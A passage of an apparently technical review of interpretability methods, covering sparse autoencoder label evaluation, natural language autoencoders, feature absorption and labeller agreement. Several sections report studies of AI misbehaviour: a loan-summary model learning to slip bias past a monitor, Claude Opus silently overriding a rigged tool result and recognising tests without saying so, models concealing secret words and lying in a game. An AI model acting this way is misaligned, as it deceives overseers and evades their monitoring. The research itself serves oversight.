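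Improving input-side labels barely changed their faithfulness. When Puri and colleagues gave the labeller 20 worked examples instead of none, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Labels based on the tokens that a feature promotes scored 0.29 for faithfulness, compared with 0.21 for the usual labels, but only 0.38 for clarity. The usual labels scored 0.17 for faithfulness in another of the paper's comparisons, so part of the difference could be noise.

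FADE also rates Transluce's labels for Llama 3.1 8B less favourably. Choi and colleagues had selected these labels for their simulation scores, but many of the features had low purity despite high simulation scores, and purity was slightly lower among the 10% of features with the highest simulation scores. Puri and colleagues' own labels had much higher purity, but Puri and colleagues had an advantage because they had used FADE to refine their prompts.

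### Writing labels from the output side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways to label a feature without looking for text that activates it. The first, VocabProj, uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which a language model applies at its last layer to give every token in the vocabulary a score. VocabProj applies it directly to the feature's direction $v_f$:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

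The labeller receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label from them. This takes one matrix multiplication, but it leaves out the effect of the layers between the feature and the output, and it works less well in early layers. The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the model on 32 short random passages, with and without the feature held at a high activation, and gives the labeller the tokens whose scores changed the most.

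The team compared these labels with ordinary ones on about 12,000 features from four models, using two tests:

- In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if average activation is higher on the first five.
- In the output test, the model continues prompts such as "I think" while the experimenter amplifies the feature, then does the same for two random features at matched strength. GPT-4o mini reads the three sets of text and picks the one that fits the label. Guessing is right a third of the time.

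Input-side labels generally did better on the input test, and output-side labels on the output test. The gap varied by model and feature type, and the largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combined labels generally did best on both tests. For Gemma 2, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test. The one exception on the input test was Transluce's labels, which scored slightly higher than the combined ones.

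Output-side labels could sometimes replace input-side ones and took less compute to produce. For SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream (the vectors that pass from layer to layer), a label from VocabProj and TokenChange together came within 3.5 points of an ordinary label on the input test. But even the best labels passed the output test for only about two thirds of residual-stream features, and for half or fewer of the features inside layers.

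Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 Gemma features where each had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. Some of these features may have bad labels that passed by luck, since the output test is easy to pass by guessing.

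Output-side methods also apply to "dead" features, which never fire on the text used for labelling. Prompts written using the tokens and labels from VocabProj and TokenChange activated 62% of a sample of dead residual-stream features, but only 9% of those inside layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker. Sentences written to fit the labels activated only 12% of the revived features, so the token lists were more useful than the labels.

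### Delphi's intervention score

Delphi's intervention score, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, tests whether the text a model writes under steering makes the label easier to guess. A language model reads the text and the tester records how probable it then finds the label. The score is the average difference between steered and ordinary text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

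Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ the label, $i$ a continuation with the feature steered, and $g$ an ordinary continuation. If the label "words about reputation" has a log probability of -12 after a steered continuation and -18 after an ordinary one, that pair contributes 6.

Steering a model strongly enough with any feature makes that feature easy to describe, because the model repeats the same words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal steering strength, which they measure as the KL divergence of the steered model's next-token probabilities from the ordinary ones.

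One feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write about reputation. Its input-side label scored only 0.6 on detection, since the feature fires wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The fuzzing scores were for labels written from activating text and the intervention scores for labels written from effects, so the result doesn't mean that an accurate input label describes the effect badly. But it is another reason not to discard a feature just because its label scores poorly. Two random controls, features of an untrained SAE and real features with shuffled labels, got clearly lower intervention scores.

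### Do better-labelled SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, examined this question using 90 SAEs for three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed the average detection accuracy of its labels and a steering score. Another language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the labelled concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluently it read. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings.

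They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau_b$, which, ties aside, is the share of SAE pairs that the rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the SAE with more accurate labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs. It was 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token and close to zero or negative for those with more than 500. The 0.54 figure may be more relevant to the SAEs people use, since those in Gemma Scope 2 are about as sparse. However, it comes from only 15 SAEs.

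Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 52.5% on average over an earlier way of choosing features, and the correlation with label accuracy fell to about zero. This second result is harder to interpret than the first, because their outline of the analysis compares label accuracy with the gain from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has less to gain. Given either result, testing features by steering with them is a better way to choose them for steering than ranking them by label score.

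### Text about a whole activation vector

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an entire activation vector in a few short paragraphs, rather than splitting a model's activity into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and applied it to several Claude models.

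An NLA has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector replaces one token's embedding, and it writes text about the vector. The activation reconstructor (AR) reads only this text and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

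where $h$ is the vector and $z$ the text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several texts for a vector and training favours those that lead to the best reconstruction. Anthropic reports the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a module that always returns the average vector.

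This loss does not require readable English, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both modules on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. FVE was 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

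### Why a good reconstruction can come from false text

The verbalizer often invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were true more often than specific ones, and that statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false statements stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

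Replacing the chronicle's name with a vaguer but true statement might increase the loss by making the reconstruction worse. The name points the reconstructor towards Korean history, and the vector for this passage does lie in that region. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the text only has to identify the vector, which a sentence can do while describing it wrongly.

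Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual statements in a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. For each specific statement $c$ in a text $z$, Dingeto changed it to a false alternative and computed

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $\tilde r$ is reconstruction quality on a scale from chance (0) to perfect (1), and $z_{\neg c}$ is the text with that one change. Overall quality was 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific statements made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed many cases in which the information was known to be present. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the text.

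Dingeto found another failure in small artificial networks where every fact was known. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote false statements that the reconstructor used anyway. Dingeto detected these codes by substituting an independently trained reconstructor. Between 53% and 89% of the coded statements affected the reconstruction with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% did with the new one, while true statements kept their effect.

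Anthropic had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Those edits would disrupt a code that depends on exact wording, but not one made of false claims, because a French translation repeats the same claims. Testing Claude's NLAs with an independent reconstructor would be a better check, though Dingeto's result does not show that they contain such codes.

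Training an NLA for longer doesn't necessarily make its texts more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less informative about how Qwen solved maths problems and when a book was written. A brief final stage of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones improved accuracy substantially, but using the same reward throughout training mostly made the texts vague. Mossing works at Anthropic and worked on the original NLAs, so this test is not fully independent.

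### Whether the text adds anything to the prompt

An activation vector carries a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a correct statement about the vector may add nothing to what a reader could learn from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked this for LIT and Patchscopes, two older methods of turning activations into text. They compared the methods' answers to questions, such as which currency a country uses, with those of the same language model given the prompt instead of the activations.

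| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, access to the activations gave no advantage. Li and colleagues also tested verbalizers containing knowledge that the target model lacked, and found that the answers often came from that knowledge. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, with the same knowledge. This makes it less likely to add facts that the target lacks, but it also makes it harder to detect when a fact came from the verbalizer rather than the activations.

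Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on most of their own evaluations, which they use only to compare NLAs with each other. Bazzani and Mossing compared NLA texts with the prompt directly by asking Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA texts about its own activations than when it read the document.

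This is good evidence that an NLA can bring out information that Qwen can't readily report. It is weaker evidence that the NLA's text contains information that can't be inferred from the prompt, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than the NLA or Qwen from the document alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the texts for the first stage of training, which may have taught the verbalizer to mention things that Qwen would not.

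NLAs have done less well on questions about what the model would have done differently, which are harder to answer from the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA text could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and none of their improvements to the method raised the score. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), an Anthropic study they cite, found that NLAs and other activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

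Models trained to hide a word give a cleaner test, because the prompt does not contain the answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA's output revealed the word for most of the models.

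### When agreement between techniques is independent evidence

Most of what an NLA writes about a model's reasoning has no answer key, so Anthropic checks it with other techniques. Suppose that technique A supports a claim and technique B then agrees. The odds in favour of the claim should be multiplied by

$$\frac{P(B \text{ agrees} \mid A \text{ agrees, claim true})}{P(B \text{ agrees} \mid A \text{ agrees, claim false})}$$

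If a claim from A is equally likely to be true or false, and B agrees with 90% of A's true claims and 10% of its false ones, then B's agreement makes the claim 90% likely to be true. If B shares the data or assumptions that misled A, it might agree with 80% of the false claims, and its agreement would then make the claim only 53% likely to be true.

The best corroboration in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 came from training data. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA text described the user as Russian well before the model wrote any Russian. In five such transcripts, the texts repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with responses left in the original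 language, and they later found such data. This is independent evidence about the cause, because the data exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. It is less direct evidence that the model had concluded the user was Russian.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. Anthropic checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. This agreement is informative because the graph could easily have contradicted the text. The texts also mentioned deception when the model gave its answer, but the graph results provide no evidence about that.

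Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that SAE features generally support the NLA text. This agreement is weaker evidence because SAEs and NLAs both learn by reconstructing the same model's activation vectors, and a language model writes both descriptions. If the prompt is about Korean history, both will mention Korean history, whatever else the vector contains. The same concern applies to the output-side labels, because GPT-4o mini both wrote them and judged the output test, much as GPT-4 graded its own labels for GPT-2 neurons.

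Steering with edited NLA text is more informative, but the result has more than one possible interpretation. Anthropic gave Opus a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Opus answered with even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Opus's activations. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so it may work like a new instruction. Opus's behaviour was also brittle in this setting, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

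The claim that Opus sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it is the hardest to corroborate, since nobody can observe what the model believes. The NLA texts suggested that Opus recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations it never mentioned this. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, from two conversations about designing evaluations. The rate rose and fell as expected when Anthropic steered the model towards or away from representing a test, and it generally fell or stayed the same when Claude rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

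All of these results would also fit a vector that only recorded how artificial the prompt looked. Šekrst and Geld point out that formatting typical of benchmarks also differs between tests and real use, and that it changes when someone makes a prompt more realistic. Separating the two explanations would require artificial-looking prompts from real users and realistic prompts that the model has some other reason to recognise as tests.

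## Abstract features and agreement between labellers

No dataset shows definitively which passages involve "reasoning", "deception" or "uncertainty", just as nobody can look up whether Claude Opus recognised a test. These labels are harder to check than concrete ones, since a program can check whether a word is "papers" and a biologist can check whether a protein contains a Nudix box. A feature labelled "uncertainty" might respond to hedging words like "perhaps", to stories about people in doubt, or to questions the model can't answer.

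### Where deception begins

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This includes a poker player's bluff but not a stick insect's camouflage. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is harder to classify, because it may be trying to mislead its owner or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened.

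Language models produce similar cases. Researchers trained one model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor didn't catch it. This behaviour could be deliberate concealment or a reflex acquired in training. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely, but say that only further experiments could settle it. An annotator would read the same summaries in either case. The annotator also has to decide whether a model that plays a liar on instruction is deceiving anyone, and whether a prompt has changed what the model treats as true. If it has, the model's false statements may be sincere.

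*The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a game in which language models lied. Features with automated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the transcripts that contained lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. The paper presents this as a failure of automated labels, but the labels may accurately describe features that respond to text about deception, such as a novel about betrayal. These features could stay inactive during a lie because liars rarely mention deception. The word "deception" covers both lying and discussion of lying, so a reader can't tell from the label which of them activates the feature.

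### Tell-tale words

Abstract concepts also tend to come with particular words. People who reason in writing use "wait", "therefore" and "let us consider", so a feature that fires on "wait" will be more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. A labeller that sees the feature's strongest passages might well label it "step-by-step reasoning". In *SAEExplainer*, a labeller made a smaller error of this kind with the film-title feature, when it generalised the single word "Hates" to a grammatical category.

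Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity encourages SAEs to pick up the tell-tale word and drop the rest. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that recurs in many reasoning passages, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread randomly over $k-1$ other directions. All the directions are at right angles, and the SAE already has a feature for each.

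Suppose the SAE penalises the sum of its activations, multiplied by $\lambda$. The best solution then shrinks every activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the cue's activation drops from 1 to 0.8. With 100 other directions, each typically has a strength of only 0.1, so nearly all of them fall below the cut-off of 0.2 and disappear. In general, the expected squared strength that survives from the varied part is at most

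$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

In the example this is about 5% of the original, and with 400 directions it is less than 0.01%. The SAE keeps most of the cue and almost none of the varied part, although the two were equally strong to begin with.

Ma and colleagues offer this only as a reason to suspect a problem, because real reasoning may not spread out so evenly and real SAEs have to learn their directions. Their experiments, described below, test whether the suspicion is right.

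### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, the division of one concept among several features, can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Both features can have accurate labels, and a researcher who wants every token starting with the letter can combine them.

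Feature absorption causes more trouble. A feature seems to cover a general concept but doesn't fire on arbitrary exceptions, where a more specific feature fires instead. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, feature 13143 fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Feature 13256 fired only on "state". An interpretability researcher found the pair while trying out DECODE, the diagnostic tool that Kim, Lee and colleagues built. Each label looked accurate on its own, and the researcher noticed the gap only when comparing the two features' passages side by side.

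Sparsity favours absorption whenever one concept implies another. Suppose that the activation vector for "state" is $p + s$, where $p$ is a direction for the prefix "sta" and $s$ a direction for everything else about the word. With one feature for $p$ and another for $s$, the SAE needs both to copy the vector. If the second feature's decoder direction is $p + s$ instead, it can copy the vector alone. Both copies are exact, so only the penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature matters:

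$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = 0 + 2\lambda, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{absorbed}} = 0 + \lambda$$

Training therefore favours a prefix feature that does not fire on "state". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general of the two stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

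Chanin and colleagues then showed that an absorbed concept can still affect the model. In one Gemma SAE, feature 6510 identified tokens starting with "s" with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where feature 1085 fired instead. Switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on Gemma's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085 was therefore carrying the spelling information that feature 6510 should have supplied.

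They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases where the main feature didn't activate at all and one other feature clearly took its place.

These gaps are easy to find for spelling features because a program can list every token that starts with "s", but nobody can list every deceptive passage. A general deception feature might be inactive on forged invoices because a fraud feature represents the concept there, and a tester would have no list to find the gap with. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is missing. Absorption is another possible explanation for the inactive features in *The Secret Agenda*.

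### Looking for counterexamples

A tester without ground truth can still search for text that contradicts a label. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used a similarity search to collect hard negatives, which exposed biases in existing labelling methods. They also divided labels into separate components, which suits polysemantic features, and revised them repeatedly through a branching search. Both changes improved the labels.

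The 2026 study by Ma and colleagues applied counterexamples to features that researchers would normally call reasoning features. To find candidates, the team compared two collections of worked-out reasoning, one of them about difficult mathematics problems, with ordinary text from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by

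$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}$$

where $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the average activations on reasoning and ordinary text and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The top 100 features in each configuration became the candidates. There were 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and dataset, and six models in total, including Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained to reason.

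To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to fire on reasoning, not fire on other text that used the same phrases, and keep firing when someone reworded the reasoning without changing its logic.

The team tested the second requirement by inserting a few of the feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. They put three such tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced existing words with them. They also inserted short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. For each feature, they took the largest increase from any of these methods, again measured by $d$.

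Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, depending on the configuration, if effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations are counted. Averaged over the 14 configurations in the main experiments, 44% of the candidates showed a large effect (at least 0.8), 12% a medium one, 18% a small one and 26% a negligible one. Taking the best of several insertion methods also makes a small effect more likely. It is safer to say that a few words strongly activate nearly half of the supposed reasoning features than that they explain up to 90% of them.

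For the features that passed, Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the strongest examples, guessed what the feature responded to, and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that fitted the guess, which counted if it activated the feature at more than half its highest activation on the reasoning examples;
- paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the feature, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that highest value.

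Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, then classified the feature. It examined 248 features, judged none genuine, and was highly confident that 236 responded to something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

The result of zero out of 248 is striking, but the test is very strict. Feature 6510 would probably fail a similar test for "starts with S", because a tester would need only "short" and two other S-words on which the feature is silent. Absorption makes such exceptions likely even for a feature that mostly follows its concept. To interpret the zero, we would need to know how often the procedure accepts features whose labels are known to be right. Gemini also had to decide what counts as text without reasoning, which is still open to dispute, although "Let's break down" followed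 by no argument is a fairly clear example.

A small steering experiment adds little evidence about whether the features are involved in reasoning. Amplifying three of the top features never improved Gemma's accuracy on two difficult benchmarks. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but on one benchmark accuracy dropped from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Such strong steering may have disrupted the model's answers regardless of the features' role in reasoning.

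Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. Information about reasoning could still be spread over many features, or a single feature could respond both to reasoning and to words that often accompany it. Their results are strong evidence that a large difference in activation doesn't justify the label "reasoning", but much weaker evidence that SAEs contain nothing related to reasoning.

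### Hidden second meanings

A label can also pass its tests because the tests never cover the feature's other meanings. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens in total. The labeller is shown only the Socrates examples. As with "2000" and "2001", a few random test passages are unlikely to reveal the missing meaning. Adding strong examples helps only if some of them mention Los Angeles. A labeller shown both might write "proper nouns", which sounds coherent but would wrongly predict that the feature fires on "Paris".

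Their October 2026 study examines what would make features suitable as the basic units of an explanation, or "atomic interpretable units". The word "Socrates" would be a poor unit for explaining how a model follows a syllogism, because it could matter as a name, as the subject of a premise or as a capitalised word. Ideally, features and concepts would match one to one. The features should also cover all the relevant concepts, none should be permanently inactive, and only a few should be active at once.

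Zhang and Wang suspected that averages over all features hide problems in the most important ones. They measured a feature's dominance on an input by its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

and sorted the features into four groups by their average dominance. The scorer then received a label and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and had to put them in order. Random guessing gets the complete order right one time in six. To check this test, Zhang and Wang took 80 artificial features and compared each correct label with one that swapped medium and high activation. Their test preferred the correct label every time, while tests that only ask whether a feature fires did so for at most 22.

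Across more than 600 SAEs, the scorer ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger for some designs, such as BatchTopK SAEs, where accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap.

The average difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, and a low score doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings, because the labeller may have missed a single, complicated one. But the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang asked for longer labels, compared features that fired equally often, and tried different combinations of labeller and scorer. They also found it in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where they could check the features against known concepts without a language model. The most dominant features are therefore somewhat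 less likely to have a single clear meaning, but most of the difficulty of labelling SAE features affects all four groups.

Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one SAE, feature 41902 fired on "the" and feature 46571 on possessives such as "my" and "whose". They rarely fired together, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction made the model more likely to output "aim". Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, in which several features add nearly the same direction in different contexts. Unlike in absorption, neither feature has to be a special case of the other. If an abstract concept were sharded this way, a labeller could accurately describe each feature's context without mentioning what the features have in common.

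### Three labellers, three scores and three experts

When there is no ground truth to check labels against, researchers often check whether several labellers agree. Social scientists similarly have several people code the same interviews and compare their codes. DECODE, published in November 2026, applies this idea to the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labelled every feature. Llama graded each label by fuzzing and detection, and embedding scoring provided a third grade.

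To measure agreement, the program breaks each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If labeller $e$ wrote $p_e$ phrases, each has a weight of $1/p_e$, so a long label counts no more than a short one. The scores for a group $k$ and for the whole feature are

$$S_k = \frac{|E_k| - 1}{N - 1}\sum_{(e,j) \in C_k} \frac{1}{p_e}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k S_k$$

where $N$ is the number of labellers (three here), $C_k$ is the set of phrases in the group and $|E_k|$ is the number of labellers who contributed to it. A group from a single labeller scores zero.

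Suppose Llama writes "missing items; legal citations", GPT writes "things that are absent" and Gemini writes "missing information; formal tone". The three phrases about absence form a group with a total weight of ½ + 1 + ½ = 2. All three labellers contributed, so $S_k$ is also 2. The other two phrases stand alone and score zero, so $S$ is 2/3. If all three models had written only "third-person singular verbs" for the film-title feature, $S$ would be 1, the maximum.

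Three interpretability researchers then spent about two hours each using the tool. They first compared pairs of features with similar decoder directions to find arbitrary splits. Next they judged whether the labels fitted each feature's passages, and finally they looked for the cause of each failure. The table lists the five possible diagnoses and the number of features given each.

| Diagnosis | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
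|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | The labels fit the shared pattern | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels miss a pattern in the form of words | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels miss a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

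Between 45% and 51% of the features count as well explained, and nearly all the rest as noisy. The three experts gave a final diagnosis by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features respectively. A classifier trained on each expert's decisions, together with some fixed cut-offs, supplied the rest. Expert 2's 1,187 cases of missed syntax, for instance, were extrapolated from six labelled by hand. The near-even split between well-explained and noisy features is therefore a rough estimate, and the counts for the rarer diagnoses can hardly be used even as that.

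Abstract patterns were easy to mistake for failures. All three labellers had linked feature 10361 to the idea of something missing. Expert 2 read the labels first, found few matches in the passages and decided that the labels needed revision. On a closer look, the expert saw that the passages expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and changed the diagnosis to well explained. The same expert reversed two other decisions in the same way. The other two experts formed their own hypotheses before reading the labels and didn't have this problem, so Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend showing people the passages before the labels.

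### Whose answers counted as correct

Kim, Lee and colleagues built a reference set to compare the experts with automated scores. It contains the 233 features for which at least one expert had made a final diagnosis by hand. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 each diagnosed these features separately. The author then read Claude's reasons and chose the final answer for each feature, without seeing the experts' diagnoses. The researchers acknowledge that the reference set reflects this author's interpretation of the categories and is not independent ground truth.

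The next table shows how well each method matched the reference set. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five diagnoses, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one.

| Source of the diagnoses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's additions | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
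| One expert's hand-labelled features only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifier's additions only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

Most of the rise from about 0.4 to 0.62 comes from replacing the classifiers' guesses with experts' diagnoses, rather than from consensus. Every feature in the reference set has a hand-made diagnosis from at least one expert, so combining all three experts' diagnoses leaves no guesses. The group then does about as well as a single expert does on hand-labelled features. Voting could help only on the 33 features that more than one expert had diagnosed. Across the three sessions, replacing guesses produced a net gain of 158 correct diagnoses, and voting produced a net gain of nine.

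The scores were particularly bad at detecting noisy features. They passed 58% of them as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, whereas the experts identified 67% to 87%. This may be partly because the cut-off was lenient. A label needed an average score of only 0.35 to pass, which is below the 0.5 that guessing gives. A higher cut-off would have passed fewer noisy features but rejected more good labels. With the 0.35 cut-off, the scores correctly identified 84% of the well-explained features, compared with 55% to 75% for the experts.

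The experts agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones, which determines how nearly every feature is classified. An author with a stricter or looser standard would have produced a different reference set, and possibly a different ranking of the methods. The study shows that people notice incoherent features that pass automated scoring, but we can't tell from it how often those people were right.

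### What agreement proves when labellers share errors

As with techniques, agreement between labellers means little if they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models do this. It compared pairs of models from a set of 71 that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

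Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing DECODE's three labellers with stronger ones might therefore improve the labels without making the labellers' errors more independent.

Suppose that two labellers are each right with probability $p$, independently of each other, and that they give the same answer with probability $c$ when both are wrong. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

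$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + c\,(1-p)^2}$$

For easy features, where $p$ might be 0.7, a label on which both models agree has a 94% chance of being right if $c$ is one third and a 90% chance if $c$ is 0.6. For abstract features, where $p$ might be only 0.4, the same increase in $c$ lowers the chance from 57% to 43%. Shared errors therefore make little difference for easy features, but for abstract features they can make an agreed label more likely to be wrong than right.

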